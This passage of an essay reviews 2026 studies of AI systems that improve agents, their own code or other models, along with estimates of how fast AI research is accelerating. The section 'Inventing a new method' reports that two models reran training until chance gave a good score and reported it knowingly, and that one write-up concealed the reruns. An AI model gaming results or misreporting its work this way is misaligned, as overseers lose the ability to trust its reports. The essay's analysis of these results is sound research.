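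| Inheritance of learned results | h | Can turn decline into growth, but has a ceiling |
| Stated or unstated objective | What K measures, and whether useful problems remain | Can end growth when a benchmark runs out, or make gains hard to compare |

Evolution has some of the same features. In the lineage mapping, h is close to 1 because offspring inherit their parents' genes. Barnett and colleagues' bacteria also became better at producing the next required type, so something like g rose, but only for a familiar switch.

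The model treats h and g as independent, but they often aren't. Shuvaev and colleagues' simulated runners inherited habits that slowed later learning, so a higher h lowered g. In HGM-Dual, a record of earlier edits made new ones more likely to succeed, so a higher h raised g.

Treating know-how as a single number also hides cases like the yeast that kept gaining beneficial mutations and was then outcompeted by its own ancestor. The model leaves out chance, competition between lineages, and outside resources. For example, a laboratory that doubles its computing power may see larger gains per cycle even if its improvers are no better.

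### Whether stronger models write better updates

Selection for better systems will raise g only if better systems are also better improvers. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested this for agent harnesses by distinguishing the ability to write a useful update from the ability to benefit from one. Each of seven language models read records of an agent's work and updated its harness, with the same three models serving as the agents throughout. The tasks came from three benchmarks covering software repairs, the use of outside tools, and specialised skills.

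The best and worst updaters differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any benchmark, and the stronger models were not consistently better. On the specialised skills, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the far more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3-235B was the best updater for software repairs, with a gain of 8.2 points, and the worst for outside tools, with 0.6. On one task, an agent had failed because it left out a filtering step. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 wrote instructions with the same sequence of steps, and either set of instructions fixed the failure.

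The choice of agent mattered more. On software repairs, Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points from an updated harness, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus probably had little room left to improve. Qwen3-32B loaded the new instructions only about 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models.

These results suggest that a more capable system doesn't automatically raise g by writing better updates. However, 3.1 points is small only compared with the differences between agents. Some gains were below 2 points, so the choice of updater could still more than double them. All seven models also worked within the same fixed procedure, which left them few decisions to make.

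In *FREEEvolve*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave the improver more control, letting it choose which tasks to test, how often to repeat a test, which versions to pursue and when to stop. In one experiment, the team changed only the model that ran this search and tested the resulting agent on customer-service conversations excluded from the search.

| Model running the search | Held-out score |
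|---|---|
| No search | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.7% |

The team used only 29 held-out conversations and ran each search once, so the order of models ranked next to each other may be due to chance. But the weakest and strongest models are 19.5 points apart. An improver's general ability probably matters more when it has more to decide, although the two studies also used different tasks and models.

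Kong and colleagues then made the search instructions editable. An outer search rewrote them, ran complete improvement campaigns with each version, and scored the resulting agents. On fresh agents in four environments, the original instructions raised scores by an average of 0.6 points, and the learned instructions added another 6.9 points.

That is a large rise in g, but it happened once. The original instructions also guided the outer search, and the team stopped at two levels. To test whether g would keep rising, they could run the next outer search with the learned instructions and see whether the gain was larger than the first. The learned instructions also did not suit every environment. Two sets, each learned in a single environment, lowered the average score on command-line tasks from 81.4% to 76.5% and 74.3%.

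### An agent that edits its own editor

In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), the improver itself changes from one generation to the next. An agent edits a copy of its own code, and the edited copy makes the next edit. The agent reads records of earlier edits, including failed actions, and tries to fix whatever made editing difficult. The search uses no benchmark scores. Two lines of descent ran for ten generations, and agents in each line could read the latest record from the other.

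Some changes clearly helped with later ones. In one search, an agent built a tool for reading long records. Its successor in the next generation used the tool to study the other line's record and copied a text-search tool from it. The final agents also used text search on ordinary programming tasks, but they never used the record reader there, so its only benefit was to self-improvement.

Yang and colleagues tested how much an evolving improver adds by repeating the search with the original agent making every edit. Its edits still accumulated, but it could not use them when making later edits. The table gives the average success on 120 software repairs for the search with an evolving improver and the search with a fixed one.

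| | GPT models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| After ten generations with a fixed improver | 74.6% | 83.8% |
| After ten generations with an evolving improver | 76.2% | 86.7% |

The evolving improver scored higher than the fixed one by 1.7 points with the GPT models and 2.9 with the DeepSeek models, or between two and four tasks out of 120. A single score near 80% on that many tasks has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so chance could explain both differences. In one of the two GPT lines, the fixed improver did slightly better. Yang and colleagues call for further work on how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

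Even a clear advantage would not show acceleration, because the comparison used only the agents from the last generation. An improver that helped a lot in the first three generations and very little afterwards could produce the same final score as one whose gains were still growing. The hyperagent results do not show acceleration either. The hyperagents' improvers transferred well to a new task but did not reach a clearly higher final level. In both systems the language model's parameters stayed fixed.

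### Training a model to improve other models

A harness can only make better use of the language model inside it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. A second model wrote the code for each proposal, and a small language model was trained from scratch with the change. The gain was the reduction in the small model's prediction error compared with a standard recipe.

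Training one model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on a B200, an AI chip. Learning by trial and reward might require testing 25,600 proposals this way, which would take about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million. The team therefore had another language model predict from the results of 100 real experiments how well each proposal would work, and rewarded the proposer according to these predictions.

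With this shortcut, the proposer learns to produce ideas that the predictor overrates. To counter this, the team periodically ran the highest-rated proposals and gave the predictor the real results. A predictor that kept only its original records eventually ranked proposals worse than chance.

The trained proposer had 27 billion parameters. On held-out tasks with standard language models, its average proposal reduced the error by 0.017 bits per byte of text, whereas before training its average proposal had made models worse. The average proposal from GPT-6-sol, a leading general-purpose model, reduced the error by 0.0065, and letting it read 300 real experimental results did not increase that figure. But the trained proposer did better in only 51.7% of direct comparisons with the version of GPT-6-sol that had read the results. It also made harmful proposals more often (39% versus 30%), so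 its higher average came from larger successes.

The ability to improve models can therefore be trained, and it is partly separate from general ability. But the proposer improved other models, not itself. A direct test of acceleration would use its proposals to build its own successor, train the successor the same way, and check whether the successor's proposals helped more.

The computation each trial needs also affects cycle time. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, needs about 100 times as much computation, or 4,500 chip-hours instead of 45. Using more chips can keep the calendar time down, but then the same budget covers fewer trials. Cycles could get longer as models grow, even if good ideas come faster.

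### Inventing a new method

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could invent a training technique as good as one people had recently developed (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper about it. Each had 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

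On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its technique also made training much slower, and adjusting for time reduces the 35% to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, then reported that score, even though their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs. If an automated loop accepted such reports, it would overestimate g and pass useless changes to the next cycle. Having people check every result would make errors less likely to spread, but each cycle would take longer.

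The later models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper during training but still did not fully match its results. This suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. However, this is only one test of one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concluded from two case studies that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify but cannot yet do open-ended research.

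### Faster research at one laboratory

AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI already speeds up research at the AI developer Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

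The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The zero point of such an index is arbitrary, so faster growth in points is not necessarily acceleration in the strict sense, though it is if each point represents about the same percentage improvement.

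In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the assessment to estimate that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, the speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

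All the forecasters now expect an AI system that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This forecast doesn't require research to keep accelerating. One of their methods extends the recent, higher rate of progress in a straight line and still predicts such a system by the end of 2027.

One version of their model assumes that AI's speed-up was 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. On those figures the rate rose, but two figures are too few to show whether it will keep rising. For illustration, the table works out three very different futures that fit them. The last row uses a method from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which estimates how long the part of the coding speed-up above 1 takes to double.

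| Pattern after November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The speed-up stays the same | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| It rises by 0.5 every six months | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| The part above 1 grows 3.5-fold every six months | 3.5 | 9.6 |

In the first row, research is permanently faster but no longer accelerates. The current estimate is too imprecise to show which row is right. If AI's share is 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to an AI speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.4. That range includes both the figure assumed for May 2026 and the second row's figure for May 2027.

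Bottlenecks will affect which pattern occurs. Thomas Kwa of METR, writing in a personal capacity, analysed how much research speeds up when coding gets faster. In the extreme case, where half of the work is something other than coding and nothing can substitute for it, even instant coding can only double the output. By the same arithmetic, the last tasks to be automated add the most speed. If AI did 75% of the work instantly, research would be four times as fast, and at 90% it would be ten times as fast. Research could therefore keep getting faster for a while as AI takes over more kinds of task, until the speed of experiments sets the limit.

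*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence that d has not been rising quickly. But a bottleneck in experiments might become visible only once coding and analysis are much faster.

### Measurements that would decide

Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. For self-improving agents, the most useful experiment would measure the improver's skill and the difficulty of further improvement separately. Researchers would save an agent and its improver at an early and a late stage, then test every combination with the same language model, budget and held-out tasks. The results might look like these invented percentage gains:

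| | Gain for the early agent | Gain for the late agent |
|---|---|---|
| Early improver | 6% | 3% |
| Late improver | 9% | 4.5% |

Here the late improver is 1.5 times as good as the early one (s = 1.5), but the late agent is twice as hard to improve (d = 2), so the gain per cycle falls from 6% to 4.5%. A test that used only the early agent would show that the late improver is better but would not show the slowdown. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison at several stages and in many independent searches. They would also need tasks on which no agent is close to a perfect score, because the limited room for improvement would look like rising difficulty.

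Cycle time should be measured separately. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting how many rounds a system needs to reach a target score on a new task, but does not yet report results. Those rounds should be converted into hours and computing cost, including the time people spend checking the work. If a system comes to need half as many rounds but each takes three times as long, it takes 50% longer to reach the target.

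At the laboratory level, METR could repeat its assessment every few months with the same method. A laboratory could also randomly assign projects to use either the newest models or models from a year earlier, with equal staff and computing power. The difference in results would measure AI's contribution without relying on researchers' impressions. If that difference stayed the same across successive trials, each comparing models a year apart, newer models would still be helping, but their yearly contribution would not be growing.

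Tracking individual tasks would help explain any change. Epoch AI has listed more than 60 tasks in AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each one. It suggests tracking the share of automated tasks over time, along with how much AI speeds up researchers on each task. Laboratories would also have to publish how much computing power and staff they added. Otherwise a rise in g from larger budgets, which would last only as long as the budgets kept growing, would look the same as a rise from better improvers.
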